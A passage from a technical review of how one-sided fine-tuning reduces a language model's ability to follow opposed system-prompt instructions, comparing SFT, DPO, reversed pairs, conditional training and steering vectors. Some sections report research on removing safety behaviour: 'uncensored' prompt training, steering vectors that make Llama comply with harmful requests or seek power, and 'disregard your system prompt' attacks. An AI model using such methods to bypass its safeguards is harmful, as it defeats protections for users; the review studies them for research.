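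Length also seems to matter. In another comparison on BeaverTails, an SFT model trained with descriptions scored −27.8 against a model that had only examples in its prompt. When Balepur and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with the same number of sentences, the score rose to −9.0. Restricting the pairs also changes which questions the comparison covers, so length may not account for the whole difference.

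It is hard to tell from these data whether the judge is biased or the answers really are worse. Prometheus's 62% agreement with the human raters on how well an answer fits a user comes from only 50 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The 66% agreement on quality comes from other datasets.

Judge bias can explain low scores for written answers, but it can't explain the multiple-choice results, because Dierking and colleagues read the model's choice directly from its probabilities. It also probably doesn't explain Gallego's results, where the judge only had to classify answers as safe or uncensored, and did so very accurately.

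### Leanings that models already have

A released model has usually been through several rounds of post-training, and many models already have preferences and habits before a new experiment starts. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways this can make a model harder to steer in one direction than the other. The model may start close to one end of a scale, or it may be harder to move in one direction even when there is room.

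They put a number of statements in the system prompt as principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and then asked the model whether it would say various other statements. Their index for steering in the positive direction is

`γ+ = [ W(p, p_max) − W(p_k, p_max) ] / W(p_max, p_min)`

Here p is the distribution of the model's answers without steering, and p_k is the distribution with k statements in the prompt. p_max and p_min are the distributions in which every answer is on the positive or the negative side, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

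A model might start at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If steering can move it up to 0.9 or down to 0.5, its indices are 0.1 and 0.3. It therefore appears easier to steer down, even though it has covered half of the available distance upward and only three eighths downward. A difference between the two indices can come from the starting point as well as from resistance. Miehling and colleagues conclude that both a skewed starting point and unequal steerability limit how far prompts can change many current models.

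A more recent audit measured resistance in models that appeared neutral. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families to choose which of two groups of people to save. They compared each model's choices without a hint to its choices when a hint favoured one group and when the same hint favoured the other. The hints included a user's stated preference, an emotional appeal and three examples of earlier choices.

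They measured each effect as a change in log-odds. Suppose a model chooses each group half the time without a hint. If a hint for the first group raises its share to 60% and the matching hint for the second raises that group's share to 80%, the shifts are 0.4 and 1.4. The model looks impartial without hints, but it is much easier to push toward the second group.

Among cases where the model had no detectable preference at the start, 44.4% showed a statistically significant asymmetry, or 43.0% after a correction for the number of tests. The figures were 39.3% and 28.6% on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, but only 8.8% and 3.4% on DailyDilemmas, which contains everyday moral choices. Each case had hundreds of answers, so even a small asymmetry could be statistically significant.

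A model's initial preference does not reliably predict which instruction will fail. In the choices about whom to save, Blandfort and colleagues found that models tended to be easier to steer toward what they already favoured, with a correlation of 0.26 between initial preference and the easier direction. The correlation was negative on BBQ (−0.37) and DailyDilemmas (−0.36), where models with stronger preferences tended to be easier to push away from them.

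On BBQ questions about a negative trait, models linked the trait to the low-income person 68% of the time, yet they were much easier to steer away from this stereotype than toward it. Earlier training against discrimination might explain this, since it would make a model easier to correct in one direction even where some bias remains. When models chose whom to save, hints sometimes moved them in the opposite direction, and their written reasoning in those cases often mentioned fairness or discrimination.

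These results make it plausible that earlier training already pushes models away from some dispreferred answers. They don't show it directly, because Blandfort and colleagues tested only released models, not versions from before safety training. Most of their hints were also mild, and a model that ignores a stated preference for one group ("I personally would prefer to save...") might still choose that group if directly instructed to.

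### Training toward each side in turn

Dierking and colleagues' experiments on value questions provide the strongest evidence against a purely content-based explanation. The researchers trained each model toward both ends of every scale, in separate runs, so the answer preferred in one run was dispreferred in the other. For Llama-3.1, the two runs also used the same questions in the same order, so their content was the same.

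Suppose that the lunch answer is simply harder to give than the swimming answer. The two explanations then predict different failures:

| Cause of the failure | After training toward the individual | After training toward the group |
|---|---|---|
| The lunch answer is harder | The model fails to put the group first | The model fails to put the group first |
| Training favoured one side | The model fails to put the group first | The model fails to put the individual first |

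The results match the second row. When steering failed, the models chose whichever side training had favoured, and steerability fell in all twelve Llama runs. A drop in the average over mirrored runs wouldn't be enough to show this, since the average could also fall if training damaged the harder answer in both. Content alone can't explain why the instruction that fails changes with the direction of training.

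The safety experiment had no mirrored run, but one of its scores supports the same conclusion. Before training, Gallego's OpenHermes model followed the uncensored prompt more often than the harmless one, so the uncensored answers were, if anything, the easier target. The model still lost most of its ability to give them on request. The other model, SOLAR, started out worse at following the uncensored prompt, so earlier training may have contributed more to its failure.

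On the scales where Dierking and colleagues' Llama model had a clear leaning, it lost its initially favoured side faster. We would expect the opposite if content made some sides easier to lose than others.

The reinforcement learning runs with weak reward pressure support the content explanation more, at least for defaults. At one of the weakest settings, both runs on the hierarchy scale ended up favouring equal voice, and both on achievement against care ended up favouring care. The models also kept their leanings toward long-term thinking and indulgence, whichever side the reward favoured.

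Part of this may come from the reward models. For achievement against care, the typical reward gap was 0.08 when achievement was the preferred side and 0.27 when care was. The ideal solution of this kind of training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(reward gap × pressure). At a pressure of 10, the odds would be multiplied by about 2.2 for achievement and 15 for care, so the push toward achievement was much weaker. Reward gaps don't explain the hierarchy result, because there the gap was larger for the side the model failed to adopt (0.42 compared with 0.31). The model's initial leaning probably mattered in that case. With stronger pressure, the default on the hierarchy scale did move to the trained side.

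On the opinion questions from the Pew survey, much of the difficulty existed before one-sided training began. The untrained model gave the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of the political questions. It already failed the steering test on more than half of them, so most of the failures after training would have occurred without it.

The value questions were also a favourable case for the dispreferred answer, because Dierking and colleagues chose questions on which both answers are reasonable. Their mirrored runs therefore don't show how much steerability a model would lose if y- were inaccurate, badly written or harmful. To find out, a researcher would have to train one model toward such answers and another away from them, then test both models under both conditions.

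A harder target could also make spillover more damaging. Suppose training adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the preferred answer under s-. If the model initially gave the dispreferred answer 90% of the time when asked, this shift reduces that to 67%. If earlier training had already reduced it to 62%, the same shift reduces it to 27%, so the model usually gives the preferred answer instead.

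## Is the ability lost or only unused?

A model that recommends swimming when told to put the group first may have lost the ability to identify which of the two answers does so, or it may still have that ability and recommend swimming anyway. The difference affects the choice of remedy. It also matters to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour permanently, because a behaviour that a model has only stopped showing may come back after further training.

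### Recognising an answer without choosing it

Dierking and colleagues' recognition test uses the same questions and pairs of actions as their steering test, but asks only which action fits the principle. In the lunch example, if the principle is loyalty to the group, the correct output in both tests is the letter next to "join the colleagues". A question counts as recognised only if the model picks the matching action for both principles.

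The two prompts differ in more than the task, although Dierking and colleagues describe them as otherwise identical. The steering prompt puts the principle in the system prompt with a command to follow it without exception, while the recognition prompt puts it in the user's message without that command. These differences could account for some of the gap between the two scores.

### Most failures occur on both tests

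During SFT on one side, Llama-3.1's recognition score fell from 76% to 11%, and its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. Recognition also ended at 12% for work and 11% for family, the two topics kept out of training. Both scores also fell together in the DPO and reinforcement learning runs, and they fell faster under stronger pressure.

By the end of training, steering failed on 99.1% of questions, and the model passed the recognition test on only 11%. So at most one in nine steering failures can be what Dierking and colleagues call a "won't", and the rest, roughly nine in ten, are a "can't".

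That label may be too strong. Before training, Llama could be steered on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. So on at least 12% of questions, or at least half of those where it failed the test, it followed both instructions without recognising the matching answers. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that the model can't work out what an instruction requires.

The two tests also share a weakness, because both require the model to output the letter of the lunch action. If training has made the swimming action more likely in every prompt that lists these two actions, the model will fail both tests, even if its internal processing still distinguishes the principles. The final score of 11% fits this account. A model guessing at random would pass about 25% of the time, since each question requires two correct choices. A lower score suggests that the model usually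 picks the same action whichever principle the prompt describes. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would an inability to tell the principles apart, if the model then defaulted to one action.

### Written answers outlast multiple choice

Llama's written answers help to separate these possibilities. At the end of training, its answers under the opposed instruction had an average compliance score of 5.12, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. Even if every answer above 4 scored 7, at least 37% of the answers must have scored above 4 to produce that average. Yet the model passed the recognition test on only 11% of the questions. So on at least roughly a quarter of the questions, it argued for the requested side in its own words but failed to recognise the matching answers in a list. This estimate assumes that the judge discarded few answers as malformed.

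The model couldn't earn these scores by repeating the instruction. The prompt required it to write only about the situation, without restating the viewpoint, and the judge was instructed to flag answers that stated a general principle without applying it. For many questions, Llama could apparently still work out what loyalty to the group implies in a particular case, even though it no longer picked the corresponding action.

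Compliance in written answers also declined, but later than multiple-choice steerability. A developer who tested only multiple choice would have concluded that the ability was gone while the model could still use it in writing. Written tests alone would have missed the early decline.

### Repairing the model with recognition questions

If the ability survives, it should come back quickly. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama models, which could hardly be steered, and trained them only on recognition questions, with no steering prompts. Each question appeared with both principles and with the actions in both orders, and the target was always the action that matched the principle.

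Both scores rose above 90% on held-out questions after a few updates. The table shows the averages at the end of this repair and the results of the same procedure on the Pew opinion questions.

| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values (CDEval) | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| | Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| | Trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
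| Politics (Pew) | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| | Trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Religion (Pew) | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| | Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| | Trained side by default | 50% | 89% | 89% |

On the value questions, the model mostly kept its new default while regaining the ability to follow the opposed instruction. In ten of the twelve runs, it still chose the trained side by default on at least 92% of questions. In the other two, this share fell to 74% for the run trained toward achievement and 35% for the run trained toward short-term thinking. Both had trained the model against its original leaning, so the repair seems to have partly restored that leaning.

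In seven of the twelve repaired models, the letters A and B together had a probability below 0.20, which makes the multiple-choice scores less reliable. But steerability also averaged 95% in the five models that kept at least half of their probability on the letters. Written answers improved as well, with compliance averaging 6.63 over both instructions, compared with 6.28 before any training. This average excludes malformed answers, which made up 13% of the total. In one run, only 21% of the answers were usable.

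The fast recovery suggests that something useful survived the one-sided training. A model learning what group loyalty means from scratch would probably need more than a few updates, and it might not generalize to work and family, where the repaired models also reached at least 93% steerability.

The result has another possible explanation. The target answer to a recognition question about group loyalty is the lunch action, so the repair trains the model to give the same answer that the steering test later requires. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt are worded similarly and that some of the gain may come from transfer between related tasks. They don't claim that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steerability. Written answers also improved, so the model probably didn't learn only a trick for choosing letters, but it may have learned a general habit of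 using the principle in the prompt.

The Pew results show that this training can do more than restore an old ability. The untrained model recognised the matching answers on 13% of the political questions, and the repaired model recognised them on 64%. Steerability also ended well above its starting level. A high score after the repair is therefore weak evidence that the ability was there all along. Dierking and colleagues didn't give the same recognition training to an untrained Llama, so we can't tell whether the one-sided models learned faster or slower than a model that had lost nothing.

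One-sided training on the Pew political questions raised recognition from 13% to 33% even though steerability fell. Perhaps learning one group's positions helped the model tell the two groups apart. A model can thus get better at identifying the requested answer while getting worse at giving it, which is the opposite of what a general "can't" explanation would predict.

### Removed or bypassed

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that a behaviour has survived. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) compared four models before and after DPO made their text less toxic. Each neuron in the layers they examined adds a vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. DPO mainly changed how active the neurons were. It hardly changed the direction of the vectors, whose cosine similarity before and after training was 0.99 (1 would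 mean no change).

Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few neurons that promote toxic words. To test this, Yang and colleagues took models that had not undergone DPO and set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity that DPO achieved, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, with about half moving slightly toward toxicity and the other half away from it.

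These findings are more consistent with training bypassing toxic behaviour than erasing it, since the parts that can contribute to toxic text are still there. They also suggest that no single part of the network controls the behaviour. But small changes across a whole network can add up, so the ability may not be intact even though the vectors are nearly unchanged. The test prompts were openings of texts likely to draw a toxic continuation, with no instruction to be toxic or polite. The study therefore explains a change in default behaviour but doesn't establish what the models could still do on request.

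*CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models forget in post-training, describes DPO as more conservative than fine-tuning on target answers and better at preserving many existing capabilities. DPO would then be less likely to erase abilities wholesale. But a model could keep its general capabilities and still lose the particular behaviour that is marked as worse in every preference pair.

The clearest evidence that an ability can be suppressed well before it is lost comes from SFT. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol had several equivalent spellings, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the spellings. As in one-sided SFT, the training loss had no term that specifically penalised the missing spellings.

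The share of missing spellings in the models' writing soon fell from about half to nearly zero, but the models could still read them. When Luo and colleagues put a missing spelling into the context, the model's internal state was almost the same as with an equivalent spelling it still used, and its next prediction was about as good. The ability to read missing spellings deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

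In between, prompting didn't bring the missing spellings back. Luo and colleagues gave the models the first half of a sequence, written partly in those spellings, and let them complete it. The models generally interpreted the first half correctly but continued in the spellings that fine-tuning had kept. Failing to draw out a behaviour with a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost what the behaviour depends on.

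Luo and colleagues also included the kind of control that the repair experiment lacks. They trained a model on mixed English and French text, fine-tuned it on English alone, and then returned it to mixed text. They gave the same mixed text to a control model that had only ever seen English. If they switched the fine-tuned model back early enough, it recovered its French at once, even though it had stopped writing it. If they switched it back after its internal representations of French had begun to degrade, it relearned French much more slowly.

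In the artificial language, relearning slowed even while the internal representations were intact, because the model first had to undo a suppression that had kept growing. For the simplest rules, a fine-tuned model took longer to relearn them than a model starting from random weights took to learn them. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that the ability was lost. But if a model recovers the ability much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, that is good evidence that part of it survived.

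The early suppression and the later loss also seem to have different causes. Tripling the learning rate sped up suppression about threefold and the loss of representations about ninefold. This pattern is expected if the training data consistently pushes the model toward suppression, while random variation between training batches slowly wears down the representations. When Luo and colleagues added a strong enough pull toward the original weights, the models still stopped writing the missing spellings but could still read them.

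These models had only 12.6 million and 34 million parameters, and the same separation appeared only in some cases in code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments also did not include an instruction that asked for the missing behaviour. Still, they suggest that an ability can be merely unused at first and then lost later in the same training run. Dierking and colleagues measured only outputs, so the late fall in Llama's written compliance could be further suppression or the beginning of a real loss.

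## Must training contrast the two answers, or only show both conditions?

The most direct way to keep the lunch answer available is to train the model to give it when the prompt asks for it. A developer can do this with two-sided SFT (design (d)) or with DPO on reversed pairs (design (e)), which also makes the unwanted answer less likely under each condition. If SFT works as well as DPO, a developer only needs good examples of both kinds of answer; otherwise, the contrast between the two answers must also help.

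### Training on both conditions at once

In the two-answer model that illustrated spillover, training under the autonomy line raised z, the log-odds of swimming against lunch, under both lines. Two-sided SFT adds a push in the other direction:

`L = −log σ(z(s+)) − log σ(−z(s-))`

Suppose the gradients g+ and g- both have length 1, so that the overlap ρ is simply their inner product. One joint step of size η then changes the log-odds by

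`Δz(s+) = η [ (1 − σ(z(s+))) − ρ σ(z(s-)) ]`

`Δz(s-) = η [ ρ (1 − σ(z(s+))) − σ(z(s-)) ]`

The probability of the wrong answer is 1 − σ(z(s+)) after the autonomy line and σ(z(s-)) after the group line. Training on each condition's example moves the model toward the right answer in that condition and, by an amount scaled by ρ, toward the wrong answer in the other.

If the model starts with log-odds of zero under both lines, both error probabilities are one half. The first step then raises z(s+) by η(1 − ρ)/2 and lowers z(s-) by the same amount, moving them apart by η(1 − ρ). When the model processes the two prompts almost identically, ρ is close to 1 and the two updates nearly cancel. With steps of size 1, it takes about 10 steps for the model to follow each line 90% of the time if ρ is 0, about 100 if ρ is 0.9, and about 1,000 if ρ is 0.99.

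A model that already prefers swimming starts differently, by moving toward the lunch answer under both lines before the two log-odds separate. If its log-odds are 1 under both lines, it recommends swimming 73% of the time whatever the prompt asks for. The error is 0.27 after the autonomy line and 0.73 after the group line, so the lunch example has the larger effect. If ρ is 0.9, z(s+) falls by 0.39η and z(s-) falls by 0.49η.

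| Joint SFT steps of size 1 (ρ = 0.9) | Swimming after the autonomy line | Lunch after the group line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 65% | 37% |
| 2 | 60% | 45% |
| 4 | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 90% |

A developer who stopped after four steps would find that the model had become worse at following the autonomy line, and might wrongly conclude that two-sided SFT can improve one condition only by making the other worse.

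DPO with reversed pairs has the loss

`L = −log σ( β [z(s+) − z_ref(s+)] ) − log σ( −β [z(s-) − z_ref(s-)] )`

In the two-answer case, this loss depends on the same two log-odds as the SFT loss, so it has the same problem. The gap between z(s+) and z(s-) can only grow through weight changes that affect the two differently. These are changes along g+ − g-, whose squared length is 2(1 − ρ). The first DPO step widens the gap by βη(1 − ρ), so when ρ is close to 1, the gap grows just as slowly as it does under SFT.

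DPO avoids the early drift toward lunch because its first two pushes are equal whatever the model initially preferred. Starting from log-odds of 1 with β at 1, z(s+) rises from the first step. But only the slow growth of the gap can offset the model's initial preference for swimming, so lunch takes about 27 steps to become the more likely answer after the group line, compared with four under SFT. By about step 27, the DPO model recommends swimming 88% of the time after the autonomy line.

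These calculations hold ρ fixed. If training also teaches the network to process the two lines more differently, ρ falls and the conditions separate faster. Either loss can separate the conditions unless ρ is exactly 1, so two-sided SFT is enough in this simple setting, given enough training.

### What the penalty adds when other answers are possible

In open generation, SFT can reduce its loss without separating the two conditions. Suppose that after either line the model recommends swimming with probability 0.20, lunch with probability 0.10 and something else with probability 0.70, and that any change to the logits after one line applies equally after the other. A joint SFT step of size 1 changes these probabilities to 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. The loss, summed over the two examples, halves from 3.9 to 2.0 because the model learns which two answers people want. It still gives the same mixture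 of answers after both lines, so it hasn't learned when people want each one.

For DPO with reversed pairs, the upward and downward pushes in this example cancel exactly, so the model doesn't change. The average loss can't fall below 0.69 until the model responds more differently to the two lines than it did at the start. Unlike a falling SFT loss, a falling DPO loss is therefore direct evidence that the model has become more sensitive to the condition, at least on the training prompts.

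Knowing which condition applies reduces the total loss by a smaller fraction when answers are long. An answer of 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 per token has a total loss of 100. If the two conditions are equally common, knowing the condition can reduce an ideal model's loss by at most log 2, or 0.69, per answer, which is less than 1% of the total. The model can still learn the distinction, because the same reduction is available on every training example, mostly at the words where the two answers diverge. But a developer who watches only the total loss could easily miss whether the model has learned it.

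SFT on the lunch answer after the group line tends to make that answer more likely after the autonomy line too. DPO's penalty counters this spillover by pushing the lunch answer down after the autonomy line, whereas SFT can only raise the swimming answer there. But DPO can also move probability to answers outside the pair, as described earlier.

### Reversed pairs in practice

Gallego found that reversed pairs almost completely prevented the loss of steerability in the safety experiment that introduced them. The table shows the share of answers that matched the system prompt when training used only the safety data.

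| Model | Training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | none | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes | one-sided DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes | DPO with reversed pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR | none | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SOLAR | one-sided DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR | DPO with reversed pairs | 1.00 | 0.96 |

After training, both models followed the uncensored prompt more often than before, and they followed the harmless prompt no less often. When Gallego added the examples about honesty and role-play, OpenHermes scored 0.92 and SOLAR scored 0.96 under the uncensored prompt.

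The models also kept their general abilities. The average over four benchmarks rose from 66.2 to 68.6 for OpenHermes and from 74.2 to 74.3 for SOLAR. The whole OpenHermes gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 52.2 to 61.7. Its average on the other three benchmarks stayed at 70.9. The added examples about honesty may explain the improvement.

These results show that DPO can teach a model both behaviours from the same pairs of answers. They don't show that the contrast was necessary, because one-sided DPO also contrasted the two answers and failed. The reversed pairs added a condition under which the uncensored answers were preferred. SFT on the uncensored answers under the uncensored prompt would have done that too, but Gallego didn't test it. Using every pair twice also doubled the number of training examples, although more one-sided examples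 seem unlikely to have helped.

The test also used the same two system prompts as training, word for word. A model could pass by learning which kind of answer goes with each prompt. The test doesn't show whether the model would respond to a differently worded request for uncensored answers, or to a request for something in between.

The 2025 follow-up on writing style covers a wider range of conditions, with four styles at three levels each, but it still has no SFT baseline. Gallego compared the models trained with reversed pairs only with the same models before that training. An SFT baseline would have been easy to add, because a stronger model had written each text to fit a particular style and level. Each text could therefore have served as an SFT target under the matching prompt.

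The scores from before training also suggest that the models needed only a modest correction. For Phi-4, the rank correlation between the requested level and the judge's score was 0.92 before training and 0.93 after, while the share of its texts that landed in the requested range rose from 68% to 77%. The model already adjusted its style in the right direction, and training mainly made the size of the adjustment more accurate. SFT on good examples might do the same.

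### Labels without a contrast

Conditional training, an older technique, is close to two-sided SFT. The developer puts a label in front of each piece of text and trains the model with the ordinary loss to predict all of it, good and bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used two labels, or control tokens, one for good text and one for bad. An automatic scorer chose the label for each sentence or line of code. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and studied three kinds of bad text: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the usual style rules.

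The most relevant comparison is with filtering, which discards low-scoring documents and trains on the rest without labels, much like design (a). Conditional training keeps the bad text and labels it, much like design (d). When Korbak and colleagues generated text under the good label, conditional training produced less bad text than filtering on two of the three tasks, while filtering did better on code style. Training on bad text under its own label therefore didn't noticeably spoil the model's behaviour under the good label. Filtering also reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two tasks, personal information and code style.

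A model trained on the same toxicity data without labels or filtering had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. The conditionally trained model scored 0.0011 when given the good label, about a thirteenth as much. Both models learned from the same text, so the labels must account for most of the difference. Evidently, an ordinary likelihood loss can make a model's behaviour depend strongly on a condition without a term that penalises any answer.

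However, Korbak and colleagues never measured generation under the bad label, which corresponds to the dispreferred condition. They wanted to avoid bad text, so they started every sample with the good label and set the probability of the bad one to zero. The model would presumably have written more toxic text under the bad label, because toxic sentences carried that label in training, but nobody checked how reliably it would do so.

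They also tested unlikelihood training, which uses no labels but raises the probability of good text and penalizes bad text by lowering the probability of each of its tokens. It reduced toxicity considerably but only slightly affected personal information and code style. On the toxicity task, it also left the model very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of general ability. So penalizing bad text wasn't a dependable substitute for a label indicating which kind of text to expect. Unlike DPO, though, unlikelihood training doesn't compare two answers to the same prompt.

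Korbak and colleagues' experiments differ greatly from the others in the amount of training. They also took ordinary models partway through pretraining and switched to conditional training for the remaining tokens. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. A label introduced late works less well, even with about 300 million tokens of labeled training.

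Part of the reason may be how such labels are initialized. In the fine-tuning runs, the vectors for both new labels started at the average of all existing token vectors, plus a little noise. Two prompts that differed only in the label were therefore almost identical inputs to the model, which is the case where ρ is close to 1 and separation is slow. "Put loyalty to the group first" is a much better starting point, because the model has already been trained on those words many times and usually responds to them.

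Dierking and colleagues repaired the Llama models by training them on recognition questions, which is further evidence that supervised training on both conditions can work. But if the loss compared the two listed options, as it did in Llama's other SFT runs, the repair also trained the models on a contrast between them.

### Steering vectors as a second test

Steering vectors offer another way to compare training on one behaviour with training on two. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's activations at one layer while the model's weights stay fixed. Adding the vector should produce a behaviour and subtracting it should produce the opposite, so the sign serves as the condition, with plus for y+ and minus for y-. A researcher can train the vector with SFT on one behaviour and then subtract it, or train it with both signs from the start.

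This test is easier than the one with prompts. For a small vector v added with strength α, the log-odds change in proportion to α:

`z(α) = z(0) + α (w · v)`

Here w measures how sensitive z is to the activations at that layer. The gradient of z with respect to v is w when the researcher adds the vector and −w when they subtract it, so ρ is −1. Training the vector only by adding it therefore also moves the model the other way when it is subtracted. Two prompts about the same question probably have a positive ρ, so training under one works against the other. Even if subtracting a one-sided vector works perfectly, a model trained on one kind of prompt might still fail to follow the opposite prompt. Training with both signs can help where the proportional rule fails, as it does for large vectors.

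In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a method called BiPO to train steering vectors that work in both directions. For each batch, BiPO randomly adds or subtracts the vector. A DPO-style loss favours the target answer over its opposite when the vector is added, and reverses that preference when it is subtracted. The reference model is the same model without the vector.

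GPT-4 rated how power-seeking Llama-2-7b-chat's answers were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without a vector, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Adding the vector moved the average by more points, but covered only 30% of the distance to the top of the scale, while subtracting it covered 70% of the distance to the bottom.

BiPO also made the model comply with harmful requests. Llama answered 73% of them with the vector added and none without it. In a separate test, Llama answered 16% of requests when each was followed by an adversarial string of characters, and none when the vector was subtracted. The vector therefore worked in both directions, but Cao and colleagues had no vector trained with SFT for comparison. Their ablations varied the layer and the number of training epochs, but not whether training used one sign or both.

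They did try to reverse a one-sided DPO run. They trained a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, to make Llama more power-seeking, and then applied those weights with a negative sign. Unlike the vector, the adapter didn't give graded control in both directions. One-sided preference training may not produce a reversible change, but the adapter also differs from the vector in its structure, learning rate and number of training epochs (two instead of twenty), and these differences could also explain the result.

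### Steering scores and suppression scores

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, provide the missing SFT vector. They trained vectors for hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", and compared three methods: SFT on answers that contain the concept, BiPO, and their own method, RePS. RePS uses pairs of answers with and without the concept, and trains each vector both to add the concept and to remove it. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model.

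For steering, they added the vector and scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one pulls it down sharply. For suppression, they subtracted the vector while the prompt asked for the concept, and gave higher concept scores when the concept was absent.

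| Model and layer | Steering: SFT | Steering: BiPO | Steering: RePS | Suppression: SFT | Suppression: RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.199 | 0.756 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 0.568 | 0.173 | 0.606 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.217 | 0.892 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.624 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 22 | 1.219 | – | 1.230 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
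| Gemma-3 27B, layer 24 | 1.228 | – | 1.269 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

RePS had the higher steering score in all six comparisons, though by very little on the two largest models. BiPO did far worse than SFT, so a contrast and training in both directions don't guarantee a good vector. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO's reference model keeps it too close to the original behaviour, which would matter most for unusual requests such as mentioning apple trees in an unrelated answer. BiPO worked better on the personas Cao and colleagues chose, where the target answers were less unusual.

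The suppression scores bear more directly on whether a model needs training on both sides. On the Gemma-2 models, the SFT vector did slightly better than RePS when subtracted, although its training never involved subtraction. On the larger Gemma-3 models, RePS did better by about 0.1. When Wu and colleagues made the test harder by having users tell the model to disregard its system prompt, RePS suppressed a set of 20 simple rules better in five of six comparisons. Training in both directions may therefore help with larger models or adversarial prompts, but one-sided SFT already achieved most of the suppression.

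Even this comparison changes more than whether training covers both inclusion and removal. RePS contrasts two answers, and SFT doesn't. The removal half of RePS training also deletes only the part of the activation that already points along the vector, whereas the suppression test subtracts the vector. So neither method was trained directly on what the test required. A version of RePS trained only to include concepts would separate the effect of contrasting answers from the effect of also training to remove concepts.

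### Suppressing a behaviour and producing its opposite

A high suppression score only means that the concept is missing from an otherwise good answer. In the lunch example, subtracting a vector for individual autonomy could make the model stop recommending the swimming pool and instead suggest moving the lunch to Thursday, or list some questions for the user to consider. The test would accept both answers because neither appeals to personal choice, but a user who asked for the group's side still wouldn't get it. Many of the concepts in these tests, such as apple trees, have no opposite that an answer could argue for.

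The power-seeking scale distinguishes rejecting power from merely not seeking it, because it scores a clear rejection 1 and a neutral answer 2. Scores are whole numbers, so the average of 1.20 after subtracting the BiPO vector means that at least 80% of answers scored 1. Without a vector, the average was 1.67, so at most 78% could have scored 1. Subtracting the vector therefore increased outright rejections of power, rather than only reducing power-seeking. But Llama already leaned toward rejecting power, and BiPO had trained the subtracted vector on such answers, which SFT would not have done.

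Refusal is unusual in that the distinction nearly disappears, because a model that stops refusing a request usually complies with it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used refusal to compare vectors from three sources: SFT, a preference objective, and the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They added the vectors to make models refuse harmless requests and subtracted them to make models answer harmful ones.

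The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but they worked through much the same parts of the network. For each vector, Cheng and colleagues identified the connections between components that carried its effect. About 90% or more of the connections in a smaller set for one vector also appeared in a larger set for another. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, whereas a random set twice the size reproduced less than 10%.

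Training with a contrast therefore seems to provide another way to act on the refusal mechanism that SFT also reaches, rather than creating a separate one. Two vectors can use the same connections and still differ in strength, so this doesn't establish that the objectives work equally well. All the vectors also acted at the same layer, which may itself favour similar routes. They left the model's weights unchanged, and fine-tuning the weights with two system prompts could rely on other changes.

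### Which designs researchers have compared

Balepur and colleagues came closest to a full comparison for prompts, training models of all five designs on the same datasets. But they compared SFT and DPO against separate baselines, so we can't use their results to rank two-sided SFT against two-sided DPO. Their SFT results also suggest that showing a model both conditions doesn't always help when it has already practised with varied descriptions.

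The table covers their work and that of Dierking and colleagues, Gallego, and Korbak and colleagues. Other researchers may have made some of the missing comparisons.

| Designs | What differs | Comparison on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | s+ in the prompt | Yes: Balepur and colleagues |
| (a) and (c) | the loss | Yes: Dierking and colleagues, for GPT-4.1 mini, with no agreed way to match training pressure |
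| (a) and (d) | both conditions, with y- as a target under s- | Yes: Balepur and colleagues; Korbak and colleagues in a close equivalent, tested only under the good label |
| (a) and (e) | the conditions and the loss | No common baseline |
| (b) and (c) | the loss | Only as successive stages: Balepur and colleagues apply DPO after SFT |
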